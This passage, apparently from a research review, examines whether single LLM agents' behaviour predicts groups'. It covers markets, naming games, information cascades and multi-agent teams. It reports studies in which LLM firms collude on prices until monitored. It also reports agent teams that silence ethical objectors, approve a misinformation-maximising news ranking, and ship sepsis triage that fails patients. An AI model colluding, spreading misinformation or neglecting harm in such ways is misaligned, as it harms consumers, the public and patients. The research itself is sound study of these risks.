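Enforcement is a better candidate. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of firms that choose how much to produce. In three pairs both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used models from different providers. A written ban on collusion in the prompt made no reliable difference. When the researchers added a system that monitored the market and imposed penalties under published rules, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Garra's hidden damages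 also worked better than his warning. An individualist can easily explain this, since a penalty changes each firm's payoffs, but a regulator could impose a penalty without knowing which models the firms use.

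## Whether market order comes from the traders or the rules

The pricing experiments used a fixed formula in place of customers. In most markets, buyers also make their own decisions, and prices still tend to settle near the point where supply meets demand. Economists have two classic results on where this order comes from. One is that perfectly rational consumers can produce a market with almost no order, and the other is that traders who name prices at random can produce a surprisingly efficient one.

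### What rational consumers leave open

*Excess demand* for a good, at given prices, is the amount people want in total minus the amount there is. The market clears when it is zero. Suppose a grower owns 10 sacks of grain and a weaver owns 10 bolts of cloth. The grower wants two sacks for every bolt, and the weaver wants two bolts for every sack. If a bolt costs 1, the price of a sack determines how much grain each wants to end up with:

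| Price of a sack | Grower wants | Weaver wants | Excess demand for grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Both people are rational and have simple tastes. Yet when the price of grain rises from 1 to 2, a balanced market develops a shortage, because the grower is now richer and keeps more grain. In the textbook account, a shortage pushes the price up and a surplus pushes it down. Here that would drive the price further from 1, the only positive price at which this market clears.

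In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out how little the rationality of consumers rules out. Only a few properties of individual demand are sure to survive when one adds consumers together:

- Small changes in prices cause only small changes in excess demand.
- Doubling every price changes nothing, because everyone's possessions also double in value.
- Across all goods, the total value of excess demand is zero (*Walras's law*), because people spend exactly what they have. When a sack costs 2, the shortage of half a sack is worth 1, and there is one bolt of cloth too many, also worth 1.

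The *Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem* states that any pattern with these properties is the excess demand of some economy of rational consumers, provided there are at least as many consumers as goods and prices stay away from zero. One textbook calls it the "Anything Goes Theorem". The proof relies on being able to choose the consumers' preferences and possessions freely, but Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that the theorem still holds if all consumers have identical preferences, as long as their incomes differ. A market can therefore behave differently from its individual consumers even when they all have the same preferences.

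This is strong evidence against deriving a market's behaviour from rationality alone. But once we know each consumer's preferences and possessions, we can calculate excess demand exactly, as the table does for the grower and the weaver. If consumers respond only to prices, single-agent tests would be enough, because a researcher could ask each consumer separately what it would buy at every price and add up the answers.

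Excess demand shows only which prices would clear the market, and there may be several. Whether the traders reach one depends on how they trade.

### Traders that name prices at random

Most large exchanges use a *double auction*, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid reaches an ask. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith reported that people trading this way in a laboratory soon settled near the competitive price, although each knew only their own value or cost.

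Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named random prices. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, each market had 12 traders, prices ran from 1 to 200, and the experiment used five patterns of supply and demand. Some programs could name any price, while others could not bid above their value or ask below their cost.

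The programs that could not make a loss captured close to 99% of the possible gains from trade, about the same as business students in the same markets. The unrestricted programs captured about 90%. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that he and Gode were convinced they had a bug and spent months looking for it, though the whole strategy was one line of code. They later derived similar results with algebra, so the result is not a case of weak emergence, where only a simulation can reveal the outcome.

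A small auction shows where such a high figure can come from. Three buyers value a unit at 10, 7 and 3, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9. At best, the buyers at 10 and 7 get the units that cost 2 and 5, for a total gain of $17-7=10$. Each buyer bids at random between 0 and its value, and each seller asks at random between its cost and 10. When a buyer with value $v$ meets a seller with a lower cost $c$, the chance that the bid covers the ask is

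$$\frac{(v-c)^2}{2v(10-c)}$$

This is 0.4 for the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, but about 0.02 for the buyer at 3 and the same seller. The pairs with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first, although nobody intends this. Mistakes still happen. If the buyer at 10 takes the unit that costs 9, the total gain is at most 6.

If the traders carry on until no acceptable trade is left, they capture these shares of the possible gain on average:

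| How they trade | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| All six name prices, and the highest bid meets the lowest ask | 99% |
| One random buyer meets one random seller at a time | 94% |
| Either way, but traders also accept losses | 40% |

Matching the best prices helps because a buyer with a low value rarely makes the highest bid. When traders accept losses, all six eventually trade, and the buyers' total value of 20 exceeds the sellers' total cost of 16 by only 4.

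Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that the ban on losses is not part of that structure. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but to stop her from overpaying, it would have to know what the good is worth to her. They therefore count the ban as individual rationality. The small auction supports them, since allowing losses lowers efficiency far more than dropping the rule about best prices. But this kind of rationality is very weak, because it only requires a trader to refuse deals that lose money. In this market, a theory of how to choose well among profitable deals could add at most 1%.

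Gjerstad and Shachat found, however, that prices in the random markets never settled. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* showed that even the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other, and that the error can be calculated in advance.

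Suppose two buyers value a unit at 10, and five sellers can each supply one at a cost of 2. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to 2. But if random traders meet in pairs, as in the small auction, and split the difference between bid and ask, the average price is 6. Both buyers still get a unit, so the market is perfectly efficient even though the average price is three times the competitive price.

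Random traders also need many attempts. In the small auction, the highest bid reaches the lowest ask in only 55% of opening rounds. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that when traders can't keep drawing new prices, refusing to trade at a loss is no longer enough to make the market efficient, and learning becomes a clear advantage.

For a long time, there was no general explanation of why prices settle when people trade. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) offers one. It proves that if a repeated double auction keeps returning to a particular price and allocation, these form a competitive equilibrium, though some wealth may have changed hands along the way. The proof doesn't guarantee that a market reaches equilibrium within a day's trading.

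### Language models as buyers and sellers

People have begun to trade real goods through AI agents. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in December 2025 in which Claude agents bargained for about seventy people and closed 186 deals worth over $4,000. Controlled experiments give a better idea of what determines the results.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model. The competitive price was $2.00, at which six trades should take place. Each market ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns, and on each turn one random trader could post a price. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and ran each market ten times. The ranges below cover the averages for the five rounds:

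| Model | Trades per round | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 36–67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 58–83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79–91% |

Smith's human traders brought the spread of prices around the competitive price down from 11.8% to 3.5% over five rounds. With GPT-5.4 mini it fell from 27.6% to 11.7%, and with the two larger models it showed no steady decline. (If such markets miss the competitive price without any collusion, a high price in one of them is weak evidence of collusion.)

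Struski and colleagues attribute the low volume of trade to a habit of individual agents. GPT-5.4 traders usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited to trade until the gap between bid and ask was almost zero, while Gemini traders accepted gaps of about $0.50. A researcher could find this habit by showing one agent a bid and an ask and recording what it does.

How much the habit reduces trading depends on the rules. Closing a gap of $1 one cent at a time takes 100 turns, so a round of 300 turns has room for about three such trades. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have allowed more. The random programs avoided this delay because they jumped straight to prices that someone would accept.

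Erdogan and colleagues varied what traders knew. Their double auction had three buyers and three sellers, like the small one above, but all traders named a single price at the same time and could not revise it. They ran 30 markets with each of ten models. When agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 captured 97.4%. When agents knew everyone's exact values and costs, these figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%.

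Knowing the exact figures led agents to demand more. In the small auction, a buyer who would pay up to 10 and knows that the seller's cost is 2 might bid 4, while the seller, who knows the buyer's limit, asks 8. They don't trade, and together they miss out on a gain of 8.

The rules were otherwise the same in both conditions, but the effect of disclosure depended on the model. In a separate experiment, where two agents bartered two goods, disclosing exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. A market designer therefore can't tell which disclosure rule is better without knowing which models will trade.

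The one-shot auction should be easy to predict from single-agent tests. No agent sees another's price before naming its own, so a researcher could collect each agent's bids and asks separately and then work out the trades. In the market of Struski and colleagues, however, an agent's offers depend on what others have already posted, so a test would have to cover many possible histories.

Real shopping also involves searching and asking questions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and customers gained more when they paid less.

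When the search tool returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gain close to the maximum possible. An ordinary keyword search lowered that gain, and so did longer lists of results. As the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

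The agents also strongly favoured whichever business replied first, choosing the first proposal 60–100% of the time and the third hardly ever. If all the proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first, so these rates alone don't prove that customers lost out. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that the habit helps explain why longer lists did harm, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor proposal first. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be less inclined to take the first proposal.

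This bias, too, would show up in a test of one agent. It becomes an advantage for fast businesses because of the rule that proposals arrive one at a time. The stronger models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of a search list, so a platform that held back proposals and showed them all together might remove much of the advantage without changing any agent. Sunder describes a similar effect in auctions, where collecting bids before matching them makes it harder for a low-value buyer to win just by being early. But he notes that auctions that match bids as they arrive discover prices faster.

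Proposals to design economies for AI agents rest on the view that rules matter most. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that a vast economy of AI agents will emerge by accident unless people design one. Sunder's results give this view some support. In his simple model, binding bids and priority for the best price guarantee that random traders capture at least 75% of the possible gains on average, and letting both sides name prices raises that minimum to 81%. But these guarantees apply to random bidding, and GPT-5.4 traders that held out for the last cent captured as little as 36% of the possible gains in a double auction.

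## Predicting a population of language-model agents from tests of one

A test of one agent could reveal GPT-5.4's habit of holding out for the last cent. Other researchers have put a single agent in every situation it could meet in a group, asked it many times, calculated what a group of such agents should do, and then run the group to check. Social scientists can rarely do this with people, because they remember earlier questions and may act differently in a laboratory. A language model given the same prompt has the same chance of each answer whether the prompt comes from a test or from a group.

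These experiments provide evidence about whether tests of a single agent can predict how a population behaves. They provide little evidence about whether that behaviour can be derived from the agents' rationality, because the researchers measure how agents respond instead of deducing it.

### Conventions and collective bias

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play the *naming game*. Two randomly drawn agents each pick a name from the same list of ten letters. Each gets 100 points if they match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent sees both players' choices and its own payoffs from its last five turns. It isn't told in its prompt that it belongs to a group.

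Groups of each of the four models settled on a single letter, although nothing in the game rewards agreement across the group. For three of the models, this happened by about round 15 (a round is long enough for every agent to play at least once on average). Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even though any letter would work equally well. When the list was the whole alphabet, they regularly settled on A, which single agents preferred by a wide margin. More surprisingly, with a list that didn't include A, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents still favoured particular letters, although these agents had no detectable preference when asked alone.

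Ashery and colleagues traced how a group of agents comes to favour one letter in a game with only two, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 tries, which is too close to half to count as a preference. After one round, it nearly always repeated its letter if it had matched and nearly always switched if it had not, with little difference between the letters. A bias towards M appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had played M and seen Q, then played Q and seen M, played M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it played Q next only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of M on the third turn was 56.3%. Agents then meet M more often, their matches reinforce it, and the group settles on M.

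Ashery and colleagues conclude that one cannot easily deduce the collective bias from isolated agents. That is true of agents with no history. But they found where the bias comes from by giving one agent different histories, so their result counts only against single-agent tests that leave out history.

They also tried to overturn conventions by planting agents that always used the other letter. To succeed, the planted agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in similar experiments with people. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any planted agents.

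### Why larger groups are more predictable

An agent that remembers up to five turns of a two-word game can have 1,365 histories. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) gave each history to four models and recorded the probability of each word. The researchers could then simulate very large groups by looking up these probabilities instead of running the models. In a check with shorter histories, the stored probabilities differed detectably from the models' written answers in 4 of 64 cases, where chance alone would produce about three. Simulated groups also closely matched groups of live agents in the three cases they compared.

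Across eleven pairs of words, interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create one where there was none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences.

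The outcome was more certain in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of the time in the smallest groups shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. An early run of luck can make either word win in a small group, but luck averages out as the group gets larger. If each agent independently picks M with probability 56.3%, as on the third turn above, M will be ahead in about 74% of groups of 25 and more than 99.99% of groups of 1,001. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

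For very large groups, Flint and colleagues could do without simulation. *Mean-field theory* predicts a large population by letting each member respond to the average state of those it meets. Let $x_k$ be the fraction of agents with history $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the chance that an agent with history $i$ has history $k$ after playing one with history $j$. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j\;-\;x_k$$

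The sum covers agents who arrive at history $k$, and the last term covers agents whose history changes because they play again. Every $P_k(i,j)$ comes from tests of one agent. The equation adds only the assumption that partners are drawn at random from a very large group.

If everyone uses the same word and always repeats it, the fractions stop changing. Flint and colleagues calculated whether a few deviations from such a convention would die out or spread. For most models and word pairs, one or both conventions could survive such deviations. Where both could, the starting point determines which one a group adopts. Large groups all start with empty histories, so in each case they always settle on the same word. For two word pairs with Llama, neither convention was stable, and large groups failed to agree, as predicted.

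### Agents that see the whole group

Larger groups can also lose the ability to agree. In an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, agents chose between two arbitrary opinions after seeing a list of everyone else's current choice. Let $m$ be the average opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first was close to

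$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At $\beta=0$ it tosses a coin.

In the mean-field approximation, the average opinion $m$ stays constant only if $m=\tanh(\beta m)$. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, the only solution is an even split. When $\beta$ is 1.5, $m$ settles at 0.86 in one direction or the other, so 93% of the agents agree. Unanimity requires a higher $\beta$. Even when all the others agree, each agent dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ has fewer than one dissenter on average only if $\beta$ is above $(\ln N)/2$. That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

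De Marzo and colleagues found that $\beta$ usually fell as groups grew. Full agreement became practically unattainable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. (These are all old models, and the more capable ones among them coordinated in larger groups.)

A larger group helped agreement in one experiment and hurt it in the other, probably because the deployment interfaces differed. An agent in the naming game sees only its own recent turns, so it responds the same way whatever the group's size. De Marzo's agents saw a longer list in a larger group and responded to it differently. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), when agents react to one population-wide figure, the error of a simple substitute model shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group 100 times larger has a tenth of the error. But a $\beta$ measured in a group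 of 10 would still give the wrong answer for a group of 1,000, because the agents' responses would have changed.

### How a post spreads through a network

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) placed 1,000 agents on social networks, where agents see what their own contacts do and some have many more contacts than others. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. A randomly chosen fraction, the *seeds*, shared a political post at the start. When a contact shared the post, an agent saw the post and how many of its contacts supported it, then decided whether to reshare it. The prompt described the agent as a user who tries to maximise engagement. An agent that declined was asked again when another contact shared the post, but resharing could not be undone. The resulting spread is called an *information cascade*.

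They then tested one agent alone by measuring its *response function*, $f(m,k)$, the probability that it shares the post when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have shared it. They ran 200 queries for every $m$ at each of 147 values of $k$ between 1 and 155, about two million queries per post.

Classic models of contagion often assume that only the fraction $m/k$ matters. For these agents it was not enough. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared the post at most 1% of the time. With 20 out of 100, which is the same fraction, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The number of sharing contacts was not enough either. This is roughly what an agent needed to see before it was as likely as not to share:

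| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

The content of the post affected resharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent reshared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, agents reshared each of the other three posts, two about limiting or stopping migration and one about defunding the police, at most 23% of the time.

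### From one response to a cascade

Getting from $f(m,k)$ to the size of a cascade takes two steps. An agent has a new chance to share each time another contact does, so the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is

$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(j,k)\bigr)$$

If an agent would share with probability 0.2 after the first contact and 0.5 after the second, the probability that it has shared after two contacts is $1-0.8\times0.5=0.6$.

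The other step is mean-field theory, in a form that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane worked out in 2007. An invented case shows how it produces a tipping point. Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares once two of them have. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of seeds, and let $q$ be the probability that a given contact ends up sharing before the agent itself has influenced it. The contact shares if it is a seed, or if at least two of its three other contacts share, and each of those also shares with probability $q$. So

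$$q=\rho+(1-\rho)(3q^2-2q^3)$$

When 10% of the agents are seeds, $q$ rises from zero and stops at 1/6, and about 22% of the agents end up sharing. With 12% seeds, $q$ has no stopping point below 1, so every agent shares. The tipping point is a seed fraction of 1/9, or about 11%. The calculation for the real agents replaces the rule "share once two have" with the measured $F(m,k)$ and averages over agents with different numbers of contacts.

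The forecasts were close to the live results. In networks with random links and an average of five contacts per agent, the posts reached half of the live agents from seeds of 5.9% to 20.6%, depending on the post, and the theory predicted 5.8% to 21.1%. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, the live figures were 5.6% to 14.7%, and the theory predicted 4.4% to 13.3%. Baumann and Starnini attribute the deviations near tipping points to the limited size of the networks. The post about the police also spread slightly earlier than predicted from its measured response, as did one of the migration posts, to a lesser extent.

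They then repeated the calculation with a response that depends only on the fraction of an agent's contacts who share, which they got by averaging the measured curves over every number of contacts that occurred. In the networks with hubs, this version predicted that every post would take off from seeds of 1% or less. In those networks, 71% of the agents had only three to five contacts, while agents with ten or more made up 11% of the population but supplied 94% of the curves in the average. Agents with many contacts share a post when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, so the average overestimated how easily the population as a whole is persuaded.

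Weighting each curve by how many agents it describes, or by how often a cascade reaches them, makes the forecasts more accurate on average. The mean error in predicted cascade size, over all posts and networks, falls from 14% of the population to 9% and 8% respectively. Yet both weightings made some forecasts worse. Averaging can make the predicted cascade too small as well as too large, so no single correction factor would fix both kinds of error. On a sparse network, when one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the averaged response gave the agent a 45% chance of sharing it too. The measured chance was 82%, and the forecast missed a large cascade as a result.

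Measuring the response in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues did, doesn't help here. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. When they matched the fraction of contacts sharing, every post spread widely from the smallest seed they tried, 0.5%. When they matched the number of contacts sharing, the posts hardly spread.

The averaged response gives an exact forecast when every agent has the same number of contacts, and its error grows as those numbers become more unequal. Errors in measuring the response also matter more near a tipping point. If each link to an extra sharer leads to 0.9 further such links on average, the chain totals $1/(1-0.9)=10$ links, so a small measurement error is multiplied by ten.

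### What the forecast needs from theory

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that they expected the full response to work. The agents have no memory, and only $m$ and $k$ vary in the prompt for each post, so $f(m,k)$ describes an agent completely. The failure of the fraction-only response is more informative, because it shows that a reasonable-looking test can easily omit something that matters.

It also makes the word "emergent" look less useful. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that "cannot be deduced or explained from the behavior of the single components". By that definition, the cascades would be emergent for someone who had measured only fractions, but not for someone who had measured $f(m,k)$.

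This result gives individualists some support, since the forecast uses one agent's responses and a description of its surroundings, and assumes nothing about what agents expect of each other. But it does not use decision theory. One could perhaps explain the responses as rational, because 20 sharers out of 100 are firmer evidence of a post's popularity than 2 out of 10, but the forecast works whether or not that explanation is true.

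The network is as necessary to the forecast as the agents, which partly supports the collective view. With the same agents and the same post, the seed needed to reach the tipping point can differ considerably between networks. A platform could also change how users respond by showing them a count, a fraction or nothing, and the same method could predict the effect.

### Memory and lasting neighbours

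Baumann and Starnini tested one small model with one prompt and four posts, and their agents had no memory. Flint and colleagues had already accounted for memory in the naming game, but the work grows quickly with memory length, because doubling the memory from five turns to ten would raise the number of histories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million.

Memory can also make the mean-field step fail. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored responses from the naming game to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement when any agent could meet any other, but they agreed in every run when each agent kept the same four partners. When the researchers reshuffled the partners before every turn, the agents again failed to agree. Agents that keep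 meeting the same partners build up related histories, which mean-field theory leaves out because it treats each partner as a new random draw from the population.

For two of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the network even changed which word the agents usually settled on. Populations of 1,000 GPT-4o agents settled on "she" rather than "he" in 95% of runs when any two agents could meet, but on "he" in 71% of runs when each agent had four fixed partners. The reversal became stronger in larger populations, so chance does not explain it.

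These results are still predictions from single-agent tests, because the simulations use only one agent's measured responses. The shortcut from one agent to many fails, but a step-by-step simulation can replace it. However, Passaro and colleagues did not run live agents on their networks, so this part of the forecast still needs checking.

They also found that the share of planted agents needed to overturn a convention depends heavily on their positions in the network. On the network with the most pronounced hubs, the median share needed was 3% when the planted agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts.

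### Free text, personas and mixed groups

Agents in real use exchange arguments as well as counts. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had more than 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, discuss mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona or expertise and exchanged short written messages with friendly and unfriendly contacts. A fairly simple formula described the results. An agent's chance of holding an opinion depends on its own leaning, plus a weighted sum of its friendly contacts' opinions and another of its unfriendly contacts' opinions.

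The formula scored 75 to 86 at predicting an agent's next opinion, on a scale where copying its last opinion scores 50. A mean-field version, in which agents respond to the average opinion of the whole group, scored 54 to 74. The formula scored 80 to 82 for a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But El and colleagues fitted its weights to what agents did in groups, so these are not predictions from tests of single agents. They also couldn't say much about how a particular group would end up, because reruns with the same personas, question and network often ended differently. They could forecast how common each type of outcome would be, typically to within about 3 to 5 percentage points.

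In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these groups and found that better predictions of individuals don't always produce better predictions of the group. A group forecast has to use its own earlier predictions as input, so errors can build up. Information about neighbours' opinions improved the prediction of individuals in all 16 settings, but how much it helped the group forecast depended on how far the new questions and networks differed from the old ones. In the invented network above, for example, an error that raises the share of seeds from 10% to 12% is small for any one agent, but it changes the final result from 22% of agents to all of them.

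Reproducing a group's behaviour is also weak evidence that a model reproduces the behaviour of the individuals in it. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), cooperation in a group of Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had in an experiment with people, but the individual agents followed different rules from the people.

Groups can also create situations that a tester did not think of. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) describes a substitute model that correctly predicted when agents would stay put in symmetrical test situations. But it wrongly predicted that they would stay put in situations that arose in real groups, where the language model acted. The researchers corrected the substitute and tried it on 44 new group runs. Its average predictions improved, but some of its predictions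 did not.

Predicting the behaviour of a group that mixes models takes more tests. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven models classify texts, then showed each the answer and explanation of a model that disagreed. A model's consistency on its own did not help predict whether it would keep its answer. Gemma 27B almost always gave the same answer when asked repeatedly about sarcasm, but was the most easily swayed. Larger models were not reliably more persuasive than smaller ones when the two disagreed.

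Laustsen and colleagues conclude that one cannot infer how models interact from their individual properties, and must test them in the combinations in which they will work. They are right that consistency and size do not predict how models interact. But their own experiment showed one model a peer's message and recorded its answer, which amounts to measuring that model's response function. Measuring every pairing is difficult in practice, because ten models would require 100 measurements of which model sways which. The results suggest a partial shortcut, because which model received the message mattered more than which model sent it.

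None of these agents had much reason to outwit the others. In the naming game both players want to match, and an agent deciding whether to share a post gains nothing by misleading its contacts. The same method might work for habits that spread by example, such as cheating. Pricing and bargaining would be harder to predict. Researchers can still measure how a seller responds to what it sees, as the formula for sellers that decide every 25 rounds showed, but a seller that watches its rival may respond to a long history of prices, and there would be far too many histories to test one by one. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurements if either seller's owner changed its prompt after losing money.

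## Whether good conduct in one agent carries over to a group

Developers mostly train and test language models one at a time. If a model's good conduct carried over to groups, a company could build a team from well-behaved agents and expect it to behave as well as they do alone, or perhaps better, since the agents could catch each other's mistakes. Several experiments from 2026 tested this kind of prediction by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of its copies.

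### The same model alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, used 12 tasks in which serving the client's business goal conflicts with behaving well. In ten, the agents were consultants writing a proposal, and the researchers modelled each request on a US enforcement case. For example, a regional bank wants to grow its profits, which Countrywide Financial had allegedly done through discriminatory lending. The other two were programming jobs. One was to recommend news articles from a set in which false stories attract more views, and the other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

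The consultants had roles such as research director or web-search intern, and they emailed each other before one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate the discussion. A language model then graded each proposal for business value and for ethics on scales of 1 to 7. It based the ethics grade on Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, so that grade measures only how well a proposal fits the developer's own standard.

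With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

A model grader might reward cautious wording, so people also rated 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. They didn't know which proposals came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, while the model gave teams 0.42 and single agents 0.85. The gap is smaller in the human ratings but still large.

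The gap depended on the model. This is how far teams fell behind single agents on ethics, on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams on the consulting and sepsis tasks, but not on the news task, where it improved both equally. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5 mini often failed to format its emails correctly.

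The team's structure mattered much less. Across 90 consulting teams with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies, the gap did not depend strongly on it. Critch's argument suggests instead that structure should matter more than the agents do.

### How a team drops a constraint

The transcripts suggest that dividing up the work was part of the problem. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. When managers passed on subtasks, anything they left out tended to disappear. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

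Agents that noticed a problem also often failed to stop it. Some consultants objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them out of later emails. In one news run, an agent devised an evaluation that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the plan.

Ignoring objectors can make a team behave much worse than its members. Suppose each of five agents would refuse a harmful request with probability 0.8, independently of the others. (The numbers are invented, and copies of one model would probably not be independent.) An agent working alone writes the proposal 20% of the time. A team that carries on without its objectors writes it unless all five refuse, which has a probability of

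$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67$$

If any member could veto the proposal, the team would write it only 0.03% of the time. The agents are the same in both teams, so testing one agent isn't enough to predict the result, but knowing the refusal rate and the team's rule for handling objections is enough to calculate it.

### Who is responsible for the whole system

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for causes and remedies using five Claude models. In the programming teams, a project manager divided the job among eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers again used sepsis and news tasks. For sepsis, the instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget could pay for treating only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of the 100 have sepsis,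 any system within the budget misses at least half the cases.

Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a small gap on one task does not show that a model's teams will behave well on another.

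On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people not to act when others could. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished system on real data, saw that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. On the news task they account for only 16%, which is not statistically significant.

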